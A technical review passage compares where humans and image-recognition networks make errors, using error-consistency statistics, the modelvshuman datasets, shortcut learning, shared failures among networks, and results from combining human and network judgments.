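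In their 2026 experiment, Klein and colleagues repeated a few images for each person to gauge self-consistency, but their main argument about noise relies on exposure time. They showed noisy and blurred photographs for 8 to 267 milliseconds and required quick answers, to see whether people would err more like networks when they had less time for later processing. People did not err more like networks, and κ between people never rose above about 0.4. Klein and colleagues conclude that noise within observers is unlikely to explain why people and networks disagree. That is reasonable for model–human κ, but we can't infer from it how far noise lowers human–human κ, because a shorter glimpse doesn't make a person's answers more repeatable.

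Evidence from a different task favours the noise explanation. *A normalization model of visual search predicts single trial human fixations* (2014) describes an experiment in which people looked for a target among several objects, with some trials repeated. Two people looked first at the same object only slightly less often than one person did when a trial was repeated, so inconsistency within each person could account for most of the disagreement between people. If naming objects worked the same way, a human–human κ of 0.33 could be close to the most that noisy observers can achieve. However, eye movements may well be less repeatable than recognition.

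The comparison nearest to noise-free comes from monkeys. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used recordings from the visual areas V4 and IT of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images. They averaged the neural activity over 50 showings of each image, which removes most of the noise, and corrected for the rest. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the combination of neurons that best separated the two and used it to place every image on a scale from one category to the other. They did the same with the internal activity of 43 ImageNet-trained networks, then calculated how closely the images' positions matched between any two observers, whether monkeys or networks.

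The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between a network and a monkey. Networks were about as similar to one another as the monkeys were, so the large excess of model–model agreement that Geirhos and colleagues found disappeared, but the gap between networks and animals remained. The comparison included only two monkeys, and they looked at the pictures without naming them. The method also removes the effects of accuracy, response habits and noise together, so we cannot tell which of them had made the networks seem so much more alike than people.

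## Fifty-two models and seventeen kinds of image

All sixteen networks in the 2020 comparison were convolutional and had learned from the same labelled ImageNet photographs, so they might have failed on the same images only because they had so much in common. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on seventeen kinds of altered image. The models varied in architecture, training method and number of training images.

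### The human data

The seventeen datasets contain 85,120 human trials from 90 participants. The 16,000 cue-conflict, edge and silhouette trials came from the texture study. For the rest, Geirhos and colleagues tested seven people on 800 sketches each, five people on 800 stylized images each, and four people on each of twelve distortions, with 1,120 or 1,280 images per person. The distortions are greyscale, false colours, low contrast, uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, three kinds of eidolon, and power equalisation, which gives every image the same overall mix of coarse and fine detail.

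The images for these twelve came from the 2018 distortion study, but the human answers are new. Everyone tested on a given distortion saw the same images. Participants first did 320 practice trials on undistorted images, with a beep after each error, and could earn a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues released the images, the human answers and their code as *modelvshuman*, a Python toolbox. It runs a new model through all seventeen datasets and produces a report comparing the model with people.

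### From many values of κ to one

Most of the twelve distortions come in several strengths, and Geirhos and colleagues calculate κ separately at each one. Suppose a person and a network each get 95% of images right under weak noise and 25% under strong noise, and their errors are independent at both levels. κ is then 0 at each level. If we mixed the two sets of images and calculated a single κ, both accuracies would be 60% and chance agreement would be 52%, but they would agree on 76.5% of the images. Their κ would be 0.51, only because strong noise makes images harder for both.

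A model's overall score is an average of averages:

E(m) = mean over datasets [ mean over people [ mean over levels of κ ] ]

Every dataset has the same weight, so the 160 edge images count as much as the 1,280 cue-conflict images. The average leaves out the undistorted or weakest level of each distortion, and any level at which people averaged less than 20% correct, because the errors of people who are guessing have no pattern for a model to match. When a distortion has eight levels, the κ for each level is computed from only 160 images.

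The scores range from 0.138 to 0.281. The table shows a selection, along with each model's accuracy and observed agreement with people on the same datasets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Observed agreement | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (transformer) | 400 million | 70.8% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 67.2% | 73.3% | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 64.9% | 0.240 |
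| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 75.2% | 0.237 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 1.3 million | 70.6% | 73.8% | 0.222 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 66.5% | 0.208 |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 14 million | 73.3% | 74.4% | 0.206 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50x4 | 1.3 million | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.179 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 76.4% | 0.169 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 59.7% | 0.165 |

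Geirhos and colleagues plot the human–human average but don't give its value. The best of the 52 models reached about half of it, so the human–human average must be around 0.5.

Noisy Student had the highest accuracy and the highest observed agreement with people of all 52 models, but its κ was about the same as AlexNet's.

### Training without labels

Eight of the models were self-supervised. They used contrastive learning, in which a network sees altered copies of many photographs and learns to produce similar internal descriptions for copies of the same photograph and dissimilar ones for different photographs. Only a final layer, which turns these descriptions into categories, then learns from labels.

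Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, found that self-supervised networks tend to fail on the same images as supervised ones, which suggests that training on labels is not why networks fail alike. On cue-conflict, edge and silhouette images, κ between a self-supervised and a supervised network was as high as κ within either group, and much higher than κ between networks and people. Most of the self-supervised networks also had the usual strong texture bias.

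In the 2021 results, all eight self-supervised models had a lower average κ with people (0.138 to 0.180) than the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.208), but some were much more accurate. SimCLR, which trains on cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of images, did well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images. Geirhos and colleagues tested supervised networks trained with the same alterations and found them just as robust. SimCLR's gain in accuracy therefore came from the altered training images rather than from learning without labels, and it brought no gain in κ.

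### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes chosen to mislead it as much as possible. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50 networks, one trained without such changes and four trained with changes of increasing size. The training did not help with ordinary distortions. Accuracy was 54.5% for the network trained without the changes and 50.1% for the one trained with the largest. Rotating an image by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

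κ moved the other way, rising from 0.178 to 0.203, 0.224, 0.239 and finally 0.240. Shape bias also rose at every step. The most strongly trained of these networks got only half the images right, but its κ with people matched that of the larger SWSL network, which had seen several hundred times as many photographs.

The network trained with no adversarial changes is an ordinary ResNet-50, but its κ was 0.178, compared with 0.208 for the standard ResNet-50 in the table. If two networks with the same design and similar training can differ by 0.03, a difference of that size between two other models means little. Klein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ranking individual models when they re-analysed these data in 2025.

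### Transformers and convolutional networks

Three vision transformers trained only on standard ImageNet had κ values of 0.216 to 0.223, slightly above ResNet-50's. Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression to all 52 models, with architecture, dataset size and training method as predictors, and found a small but statistically significant advantage in κ for transformers (p = 0.02). The evidence is modest because it comes from a handful of transformers and the regression counts close variants of one model as separate cases.

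In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four transformers with one convolutional network, a ResNet-50 from the BiT-M family. All five were trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the amount of data does not explain differences between them. On cue-conflict images, the transformers had higher κ with people and a stronger shape bias than the ResNet-50.

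Tuli and colleagues also wanted to know which wrong answers the models gave. They counted how often each observer mistook each of the sixteen categories for each of the other fifteen, and divided the 240 counts by the observer's total number of errors. This gives a distribution p for one observer and q for another. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two:

JS(p, q) = √( ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m) ), where m = (p + q)/2 and D(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

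The distance is 0 if two observers divide their errors among the 240 kinds in the same proportions. By this measure the ResNet was closer to people than the transformers were, the opposite of the result for κ. The transformers were closer again when Tuli and colleagues counted only which categories an observer got wrong, and not which wrong answers it gave. Like confusion matrices, neither distance shows whether two observers failed on the same pictures. But the reversal suggests that a model can become more like people in which categories it gets wrong while its wrong answers become less like theirs.

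Tuli and colleagues next trained the ResNet and the smallest transformer further on ImageNet photographs altered by rotation, blur, noise, colour changes, edge filtering and blanked-out rectangles. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's κ with people fell significantly and the transformer's did not change significantly. Raising a network's shape bias therefore does not guarantee more human-like errors, although κ rose with shape bias in the networks trained on stylized images and in those trained adversarially.

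The transformers' advantage on cue-conflict images also does not extend to the other datasets. The BiT-M ResNet-50 in the 2021 study, trained on 14 million images, had an average κ of 0.240 across all seventeen datasets. The two transformers trained on the same number of images averaged 0.209 and 0.206.

### More training images

Larger training sets had the biggest effect on accuracy. The best models matched or exceeded people on most of the seventeen datasets, though people saw each image only briefly. In the regression, training set size was also the strongest predictor of κ (p < 0.001).

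Training on more images had an uneven effect on κ. All six BiT-M networks, which are versions of ResNet trained on 14 million images, scored between 0.204 and 0.252. One of the two SWSL (semi-weakly supervised learning) networks is a ResNet-50, so it can be compared more closely with the standard ResNet-50. Training on 940 million images instead of 1.3 million raised its accuracy from 55.9% to 67.7%, but its κ was 0.211, almost the same as the standard network's 0.208. The two transformers trained on 14 million images were more accurate than their counterparts trained on 1.3 million but had slightly lower κ.

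Geirhos and colleagues had "mixed feelings" about the benefits of larger datasets. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists had proposed many architectural changes that might bring machine vision closer to human vision, and simply adding images seemed a disappointing alternative. *The bittersweet lesson*, a later summary of the same data, nonetheless describes the progress of recent models as substantial.

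The *modelvshuman* leaderboard has since added ViT-22B, a transformer trained on 4 billion images, ten times as many as CLIP. Its most accurate version gets 83.7% of the altered images right. The leaderboard lists κ for two versions, at 0.258 and 0.281, and neither is higher than CLIP's.

### CLIP and Noisy Student

CLIP learned by matching each of 400 million images to its accompanying text. Of the 52 models, it had the highest κ with people, and Geirhos and colleagues ran several tests to find out why.

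The amount of data does not seem to be enough by itself, because Noisy Student trained on 300 million images and had a κ of only 0.169. However, Noisy Student learned from labels that another model generated, whereas CLIP learned from text that came with the images on the web. The models therefore differ in data quality as well as in architecture and training method.

About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but better labels are unlikely to explain CLIP's result. Geirhos and colleagues used CLIP to relabel the ImageNet photographs, then trained one new ResNet-50 on CLIP's top answer for each photograph and another on CLIP's probabilities for all the categories. Neither did much better than the standard network on any measure. The experiment does not test what CLIP may have gained from the variety of its own images and texts.

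A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did poorly on nearly all the altered images, even though it was also trained to match images with text. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that CLIP's advantage depends on the combination of its training method and its architecture.

CLIP's training data may also have included some of these alterations. Geirhos and colleagues think that it probably contained greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but few eidolons or cue-conflict images. Drawings are common on the web, so sketches were probably less new to CLIP than to a network trained on ImageNet.

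Accuracy may account for part of the difference in κ between CLIP and Noisy Student. Suppose that people get 70% of the images right, which is plausible because the ViT-L with 73.3% was more accurate than they were. The highest κ with people would then be 0.98 for a model with CLIP's accuracy but 0.65 for one with Noisy Student's, which must be right on many images that people get wrong. CLIP's κ is 29% of its limit, and Noisy Student's is 26%. This calculation is rough because it treats dozens of conditions as one, but it suggests that the two models may differ less in which images are hard for them than their κ values imply.

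### The sketch images

For the sketches, Geirhos and colleagues show κ for every pair among the seven people and 52 models in a matrix. Most models form one large cluster with high κ throughout, which includes standard, self-supervised and adversarially trained networks as well as transformers. People form a separate cluster and agree closely with one another but little with most models.

CLIP and the SWSL networks make the clusters less distinct. Some data-rich models agreed more with people than with the standard networks, and Geirhos and colleagues describe them as the first to do so.

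On two other kinds of image, a few models' agreement with people also fell within the range of individual participants. On edge images, one of the ten participants, who had scored only 61%, agreed with people less than CLIP did. On silhouettes, one participant agreed with people less than even the standard ResNet-50 did.

### Twelve datasets against five

The results for sketches look much better than the average over all seventeen datasets. Geirhos and colleagues found that this was because the datasets fall into two groups.

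People were more accurate than the models on sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and blurred images. On these images, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly, and training on more images improved both accuracy and κ. CLIP did best among the models trained on large datasets, closely followed by SWSL.

On the other twelve datasets, which are the stylized images and all the distortions except blur, the best models were more accurate than people. The errors of more accurate models were no more human-like than those of less accurate ones, and κ between models and people stayed far below κ between people.

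The near-perfect relation on the five datasets may partly reflect the upper limit that accuracy places on κ, as with the silhouettes in 2020. For a person who gets 87% of edge images right, the limit is 0.05 with a network that gets 14% right, 0.37 with one that gets 60% right and 0.75 with one that gets 80% right. κ need not follow its limit, so the improvement may still be meaningful, but the relation alone doesn't show how much of the improvement reflects a change in which images the models find hard.

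The twelve datasets are therefore the more informative group. If better recognition alone made models err on the same images as people, κ should have risen with accuracy there too, at least until the models became more accurate than people.

Geirhos and colleagues noticed the division only after seeing the results, and its cause is not obvious. All five datasets in the smaller group remove fine surface detail or make it misleading, but stylized images also have misleading textures and belong to the larger group. Whether humans or models were more accurate on a dataset predicts its group better than the kind of information the alteration removes. Researchers later regrouped the same data by difficulty.

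### Agreement between models on plain and altered images

Published values of model–model κ allow a rough comparison between kinds of image. The table gives κ for two pairs of models from the 2021 study, all trained on standard ImageNet, and the averages for the sixteen networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2020. ViT-S is a small vision transformer.

| Images | ResNet-50 and VGG-16 | ResNet-50 and ViT-S | Sixteen networks, average |
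|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 0.74 | 0.67 | – |
| Silhouette | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Edge | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Cue-conflict | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Stylized | 0.56 | 0.43 | – |
| Plain photographs | – | – | 0.43 |

Both pairs agreed well beyond chance on every kind of altered image. On silhouettes, edge images and cue-conflict images, even ResNet-50 and the transformer agreed more than two people did on average. The transformer shared many of ResNet-50's errors despite its very different architecture. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts.

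The sixteen networks agreed less on plain photographs than on any of the altered images, partly because they had trained on those photographs, which lowers agreement. Altering an image might also make models more alike, since agreement among the ten networks that Klein, Brendel and Wichmann tested averaged only 0.33 even on plain photographs they hadn't trained on.

The networks that Mania and colleagues compared agreed much more on undistorted photographs, with a value of roughly 0.6, so low agreement is not a general property of undistorted images. Those networks had to choose among 1,000 narrow classes, so they made many more errors than networks choosing among sixteen broad categories. κ also varies widely among the kinds of altered image, and the available values do not show that distortion itself raises or lowers agreement between models.

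Published tables do not give model–model κ at increasing strengths of a single distortion. For people, Geirhos and colleagues report that κ often rises at moderate strengths and falls at high ones. Models might not follow this pattern, because under strong noise a network tends to give the same answer for almost every image. In the 2020 study of self-supervised training by Geirhos and colleagues, that answer was "knife" for ResNet-50 and "clock" for three of the self-supervised networks.

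If each network gave only its most frequent answer, κ would depend on what that answer was. It would be 1 between any two of the "clock" networks, but about −0.07 between one of them and the "knife" network. The 2021 averages leave out levels at which people score below 20%, which removes some of these cases, but a network may give the same answer to every image at a noise level where people still score above 20%.

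## Why networks fail together, and what that costs when they are combined

Networks may share so many errors because they learned the same superficial cues from their training photographs, because some images are hard for any network, or because most of the networks compared were trained in much the same way. These explanations overlap, and experiments have only partly separated them. The answer also matters in practice, because a second network is a useful check on the first only if it is often right where the first is wrong.

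### Shared shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue, such as texture, that predicts the right answer in the training images but stops working when the images change. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks fail together because they learn the same shortcuts. They expected a more flexible architecture to change little, because a network that can learn more kinds of rule can still learn the shortcut. They saw a parallel in adversarial examples, where a small change to an image that misleads one network usually misleads others too.

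They drew two predictions from this. First, two networks with the same architecture but trained on very different datasets should agree less than two networks with different architectures trained on the same dataset. Second, a ResNet-50 should agree more with a flexible transformer than with BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The table gives κ between a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and four other networks.

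| Other network | Sketch | Silhouette | Edge | Cue-conflict | Stylized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| ViT-S (transformer), trained on ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| BagNet-9, trained on ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Both predictions held on all five kinds of image, but two cases were close. On silhouettes, the two ResNets agreed almost as much as the ResNet and VGG-16 did. This may be because stylized ImageNet contains the same objects with the same labels as ImageNet and mainly removes texture, a cue silhouettes lack anyway. On cue-conflict images, BagNet-9 came close to the transformer. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that BagNet-9 may be flexible enough to learn nearly the same rule as ResNet-50 for these images,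 but they allow that the hypothesis may be wrong. Their first explanation is plausible if ResNet-50 relies mostly on texture here, because small patches contain plenty of texture.

Differences in accuracy complicate both tests. ResNet-50 got only 14% of the edge images right. If the network trained on stylized images got half of them right, κ between the two could not exceed 0.28, far below VGG-16's 0.68. The measured 0.10 is well below that limit, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the table overstates the effect of the training images. The same problem affects BagNet-9 wherever its accuracy is far from ResNet-50's.

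The tests support the claim that networks agree because they learned from similar images, but they provide little evidence about what the networks learned. Other evidence, such as the texture experiments, is needed to determine whether the networks learned superficial cues, as the word "shortcut" implies.

### Images that are easy or hard for every network

Networks could also agree because of the test images. If some pictures are hard for any classifier, networks with nothing else in common will still fail on them together. Mixing weak and strong noise raises κ between independent observers for the same reason.

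Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, investigated this on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 and then other networks, most of which differed from it in only one respect, such as the random starting weights, the order of the training images, the learning rate, the length of training or the architecture. In one condition, two networks learned from separate halves of ImageNet. On the 50,000 validation images, κ was around 0.7 whatever the difference. Replacing the ResNet with a DenseNet-121 changed κ about as little as allowing small random variations in the graphics card's arithmetic.

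Networks trained on separate halves of ImageNet still fail alike, so memorising the same pictures can't be the reason. Shortcuts remain a possible explanation, because two random halves would contain the same ones.

Meding and colleagues counted how many of 13 such networks got each image right. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of images and practically never all wrong. They found a similar pattern for eleven models chosen to be as different as possible, among them a transformer, a recurrent network, CLIP, SimCLR, an adversarially trained network and a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. At least ten of the eleven were right on 46.0% of the images, which they call "trivial", and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%, which they call "impossible".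 Wrong labels account for only a small part of the impossible images.

When they removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell sharply, in many cases nearly to 0. They concluded that the mixture of very easy and very hard images had hidden real differences between the models.

This test is weaker than it looks, because the procedure itself lowers κ. Removing the images on which all 13 networks agree removes no disagreements between any pair, so the same number of disagreements is spread over far fewer images. At 69% accuracy and a κ of 0.7, two networks disagree on about 13% of all images. After the removal, they disagree on 34% of the remaining images, and κ drops to about 0.31. Meding and colleagues point out that two models could still agree on the remaining images, and a very similar pair would. But average κ would fall whatever made the networks agree. A shared shortcut would also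 divide the images into those where it works for every network and those where it fails for every network.

An artificial dataset in the same study gives better evidence that difficulty alone can make networks agree. Each image is pure random noise, and the 100 classes differ only in how widely the pixel values spread. A spread of 1 is easy to tell from a spread of 2, but 99 is hard to tell from 100. Networks trained on these images had similarly high κ, and again most images were either easy for all of them or hard for all of them. The networks cannot be using some superficial cue instead of the spread, because nothing else distinguishes the classes.

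Meding and colleagues also asked whether people can see which photographs are hard for networks. Nine people looked at 149 pairs, each with one image that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, and chose the one they thought was easier for a network. They were correct 81% of the time on average, and the least accurate person was correct 72% of the time. Only two of the nine knew nothing about research on these networks, but the task does not seem to need much expertise.

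In a second experiment, eight people described 300 images. The networks averaged 64% accuracy on images that people thought had one main category and 37% on images without one. Accuracy was 61% for objects shown in a normal way and 34% for those shown in a very odd way. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from photographs that show several objects when the official label names only one. But these factors only partly explained the difference, and Meding and colleagues say they don't know what makes an image trivial or impossible.

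Difficulty in this general sense cannot explain why networks agree so much more with one another than with people. Most people recognise a cat whose outline is filled with elephant skin, but most standard networks do not, so the image cannot be hard simply because it shows too little. How hard an image is depends partly on what the observer has learned, and therefore on training. Geirhos and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the two explanations may be connected, because the many trivially easy images in ImageNet may lead every architecture to rely on the same features.

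### Networks with different training

The controlled changes in *Trivial or impossible* never replaced ImageNet photographs with images from another source. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared 82 models, some trained on quite different datasets. They used a ResNet-50 as the reference and sorted the other models by how far their training departed from it. From smallest to largest, the changes were a new random initialization, different training settings, a different architecture, a different training objective and a different dataset. The main comparison included only models with 74 to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, which mostly avoids the problem of unequal accuracies.

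Their measure is the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right, which equals 1 − c_obs. This share and the two models' accuracies determine κ.

| Model compared with ResNet-50 | Main difference | Only one right | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5% | 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | Architecture | 10.8% | 0.70 |
| VGG-19 | Architecture | 12.3% | 0.67 |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 0.65 |
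| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Architecture | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| CLIP, small, with ImageNet-trained final layer | Objective and data | 16.9% | 0.54 |
| CLIP, large, zero-shot | Objective and data | 21.4% | 0.40 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and data | 23.0% | 0.37 |

ALIGN, like CLIP, learned to match web images with text. A zero-shot model picks the category whose name best matches the image, without having been trained on ImageNet's labels.

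Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge. This is true of their group averages, but the groups overlap. SimCLR, which learned from ImageNet without labels, agreed with ResNet-50 more than a transformer trained with labels did. Changing the objective but keeping the same photographs therefore did not make a large difference, which is consistent with the 2020 results on self-supervised networks. The largest differences came from CLIP and ALIGN, but both the objective and the data changed in these models, so we can't tell from them which mattered more.

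Training even one layer on ImageNet apparently makes a model's errors more like those of other ImageNet models. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained a new final layer for ALIGN on ImageNet, its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 84.7%. This widened the accuracy gap with ResNet-50 and so lowered the highest κ the two models could reach, but their κ still rose from 0.37 to 0.47. The same change raised the large CLIP model's κ with ResNet-50 from 0.40 to 0.48. Some of the increase may only reflect labelling, since a model trained on ImageNet can learn which of several objects in an image the official label usually names.

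The small CLIP model was better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on animals and other natural subjects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this is because CLIP's training images were collected separately. Differences between architectures did not correspond to groups of classes in this way.

Two newer studies also concern data and architecture, though neither measures κ between networks trained on different data. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested hundreds of models on objects broken into fragments. Accuracy correlated strongly with training set size (r = 0.81) and more weakly with computation per image (r = 0.33), and both mattered more than architecture.

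*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares how ten architectures classify every pixel in the same hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light per pixel. The architectures differed clearly in performance, but the average overlap between two models' errors was 0.47, and 0.54 among the best four. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Nearly all of these belonged to two classes, which suggests that those classes were hard to identify from the available data. When pixels are grouped by how many models missed them, the groups shrink up to six models and grow again at nine and ten, much like the pattern in *Trivial or impossible*. The overlap is not corrected for chance, and it may not carry over to photographs of objects.

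The evidence suggests that training data affects which images are hard for networks more than architecture does. These studies still lack the comparison that would settle the question, between two networks that have the same architecture and objective and are equally accurate on the test images, but are trained on unrelated collections of ordinary photographs.

### How often both observers fail

Whatever causes them, shared errors limit how much a second observer can help. Suppose two observers each fail on a share q of the images. Geirhos and colleagues define κ in a way that also fixes how often both fail. The two observers disagree on 2q(1 − q)(1 − κ) of the images, and because their error rates are equal, each of them is the one who fails in half of these cases. Subtracting that half from q leaves the images on which both fail:

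P(both fail) = q² + q(1 − q)κ

The first term is the rate for independent observers, and the second is the increase due to shared errors. The table shows the formula's results for an error rate of 25%, using κ values from the 2020 cue-conflict experiment.

| κ | Source of the value | Both fail | Second fails if the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent observers | 6.3% | 25% |
| 0.068 | ResNet-50 and a person | 7.5% | 30% |
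| 0.331 | Two people | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.711 | ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 19.6% | 78% |

At the highest κ, a second observer also gets wrong nearly four in five of the images that the first gets wrong. This is only an illustration, because the real networks got far fewer than 75% of the cue-conflict images right, and their κ might differ at that accuracy.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared ImageNet models with error rates close to 25%. ResNet-50 and a copy trained from a different random start both failed on 19.4% of the images. ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN both failed on 12.5%. If their errors were independent, two models this accurate would both fail on about 5.8%. The researchers combined each pair by merging the two models' scores for every category. ResNet-50 and its copy reached 77.3% accuracy, barely better than either alone. ResNet-50 and ALIGN reached 83.4%, although ALIGN alone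 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50.

Even a much less accurate model can help if its errors are different enough. Combining ResNet-50 with a zero-shot CLIP model that had 63% accuracy raised accuracy from about 76% to 78%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues improved on a model with 82.9% accuracy, reaching 86.7% by adding only models that scored below 78%.

Combining two models that both misclassify an image can occasionally produce the correct answer, because the correct category can rank high for both without being either model's first choice. This corrected 1.3% of the joint failures when the models differed only in their random initialization, and 6.8% when they were trained on different datasets.

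Asking one model twice usually helps even less. In the path-following tests of *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, κ between runs of GPT-5.4 was 0.78. At that κ, two runs that each failed on 25% of the images would both fail on 20.9% of them.

### A person and a network together

The low κ between people and networks is a problem for modeling human vision but an advantage when combining human and network judgments. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured this advantage in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*.

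The study used 1,200 ImageNet photographs from the same sixteen categories as the earlier laboratory studies and distorted each with four strengths of phase noise, producing 4,800 images. At least six people classified each image, and the 145 participants gave 28,997 answers, rating their confidence in each as low, medium or high. The machine answers came from AlexNet, DenseNet-161, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19. Each network had four versions, ranging from no extra training on noisy images to ten passes through them, so that some were less accurate than people and others more accurate.

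Steyvers and colleagues then combined answers in pairs: two people, two networks, or one of each. In their statistical model, every observer has an internal score for each category, which tends to be higher for the correct one. They knew the networks' scores and inferred people's scores from the category each person chose and their confidence rating. They also estimated how strongly two observers' scores correlate after accounting for the correct answer. This correlation is high if the same images tend to mislead both observers towards the same category.

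For the weakest noise and networks with one pass of extra training, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations can't be compared directly with the earlier κ values. People and networks again agreed least with each other, but people agreed with one another about as much as networks did, unlike in the 2020 comparison. A likely reason is that the statistical model treats some of the randomness in people's answers as noise, separate from their internal scores, which would fit the monkey results of Qian, Geisler and Wei.

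A person paired with a network often beat both two people and two networks, especially under strong noise. This could happen even when the network was less accurate than the person, or the person less accurate than the network. But a person paired with AlexNet, which had low accuracy, did not always do better than two people.

The theory in the same paper explains these limits. Define an observer's signal strength as the distance between the average scores for correct and incorrect categories, divided by the spread of the scores. If two equally good observers have scores that correlate at ρ, combining them in the best way multiplies the signal strength by

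√(2 / (1 + ρ))

Steyvers and colleagues based their predictions on correlations of 0.71 between two networks, 0.62 between two people and 0.33 between a person and a network. With these correlations, adding a second network to the first improves the signal by 8%, adding a second person to the first improves it by 11%, and combining a person with a network of equal strength improves it by 23%.

The mixed pair loses some of this advantage if its two members are unequal. With the same correlations, a person needs at least 72% of a network's signal strength for the mixed pair to beat two such networks, and a network needs at least 79% of a person's signal strength for the mixed pair to beat two such people. If people's and networks' scores were completely uncorrelated, these thresholds would fall to 41% and 48%. Combining observers who make different errors therefore helps only when both are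 reasonably good at the task.

Members of a mixed pair also disagree more often, so they need a way to choose between their answers. For the strongest noise, mixed pairs averaged 63.6% accuracy when the statistical model was given only the two answers, and 74.8% when it was also given both observers' confidence and which categories each tended to confuse. The network's full set of scores helped most. The person's three-level confidence rating helped about as much as the information on confused categories, and collecting it takes only one extra response per image.

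Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers afterwards, using a model fitted to images with known labels. The participants never saw a network's answer, so the experiment does not show whether people would know when to accept one. The pairs of networks were also easy to beat, because all five networks were convolutional and pretrained on ImageNet. Pairing one of them with a model like ALIGN would probably help more than pairing it with another of the five did, which would narrow the range in which a person is the better partner.

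*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a review of such work, points out that many studies test something easier. They find that people do better with a machine's advice than without it, mostly in cases where the machine was already more accurate than the people. Those people could have improved by accepting every answer from the machine, and the machine would have done just as well without them. The review therefore considers it more informative to test whether a person and a machine together outperform both the person alone and the machine alone.

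## Attempts to make models err like people

None of the 52 models in the 2021 comparison had a κ with people above 0.281. Since then, researchers have tried a much larger network, other training objectives and other kinds of training image. Most of them tested their models with the *modelvshuman* toolbox and its seventeen datasets, so their κ values are comparable with the earlier ones.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, by Max Wolff, Thomas Klein and colleagues, reports that people average 72% accuracy on these datasets and that κ between two people averages 0.43, a little below the 0.5 that earlier descriptions imply. Wolff and colleagues also calculated, for every possible accuracy, the highest average κ that any set of answers could reach with these people. At a given accuracy, κ is highest when a model is right on the images that the most people got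 right and wrong on the rest. The highest possible κ is 0.674, at 67% accuracy, and the limit falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. As before, a rise in κ may therefore reflect only a closer match in accuracy.

### A much larger transformer

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, a network that differs from earlier vision transformers mainly in its size. It has 22 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts during training. The researchers trained it on 4 billion images, then trained three copies further on ImageNet, each with images of a different size. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists the scores of all three.

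| Image size in the final training | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 83.7% | 0.197 |
| 384 pixels | 79.8% | 0.258 |
| 560 pixels | 63.9% | 0.281 |

Dehghani and colleagues report that ViT-22B set a record on every measure in the toolbox, but the records came from different versions of the model. The most accurate version has a lower κ than an ordinary ResNet-50. The version with the highest κ matches CLIP on that measure but is less accurate.

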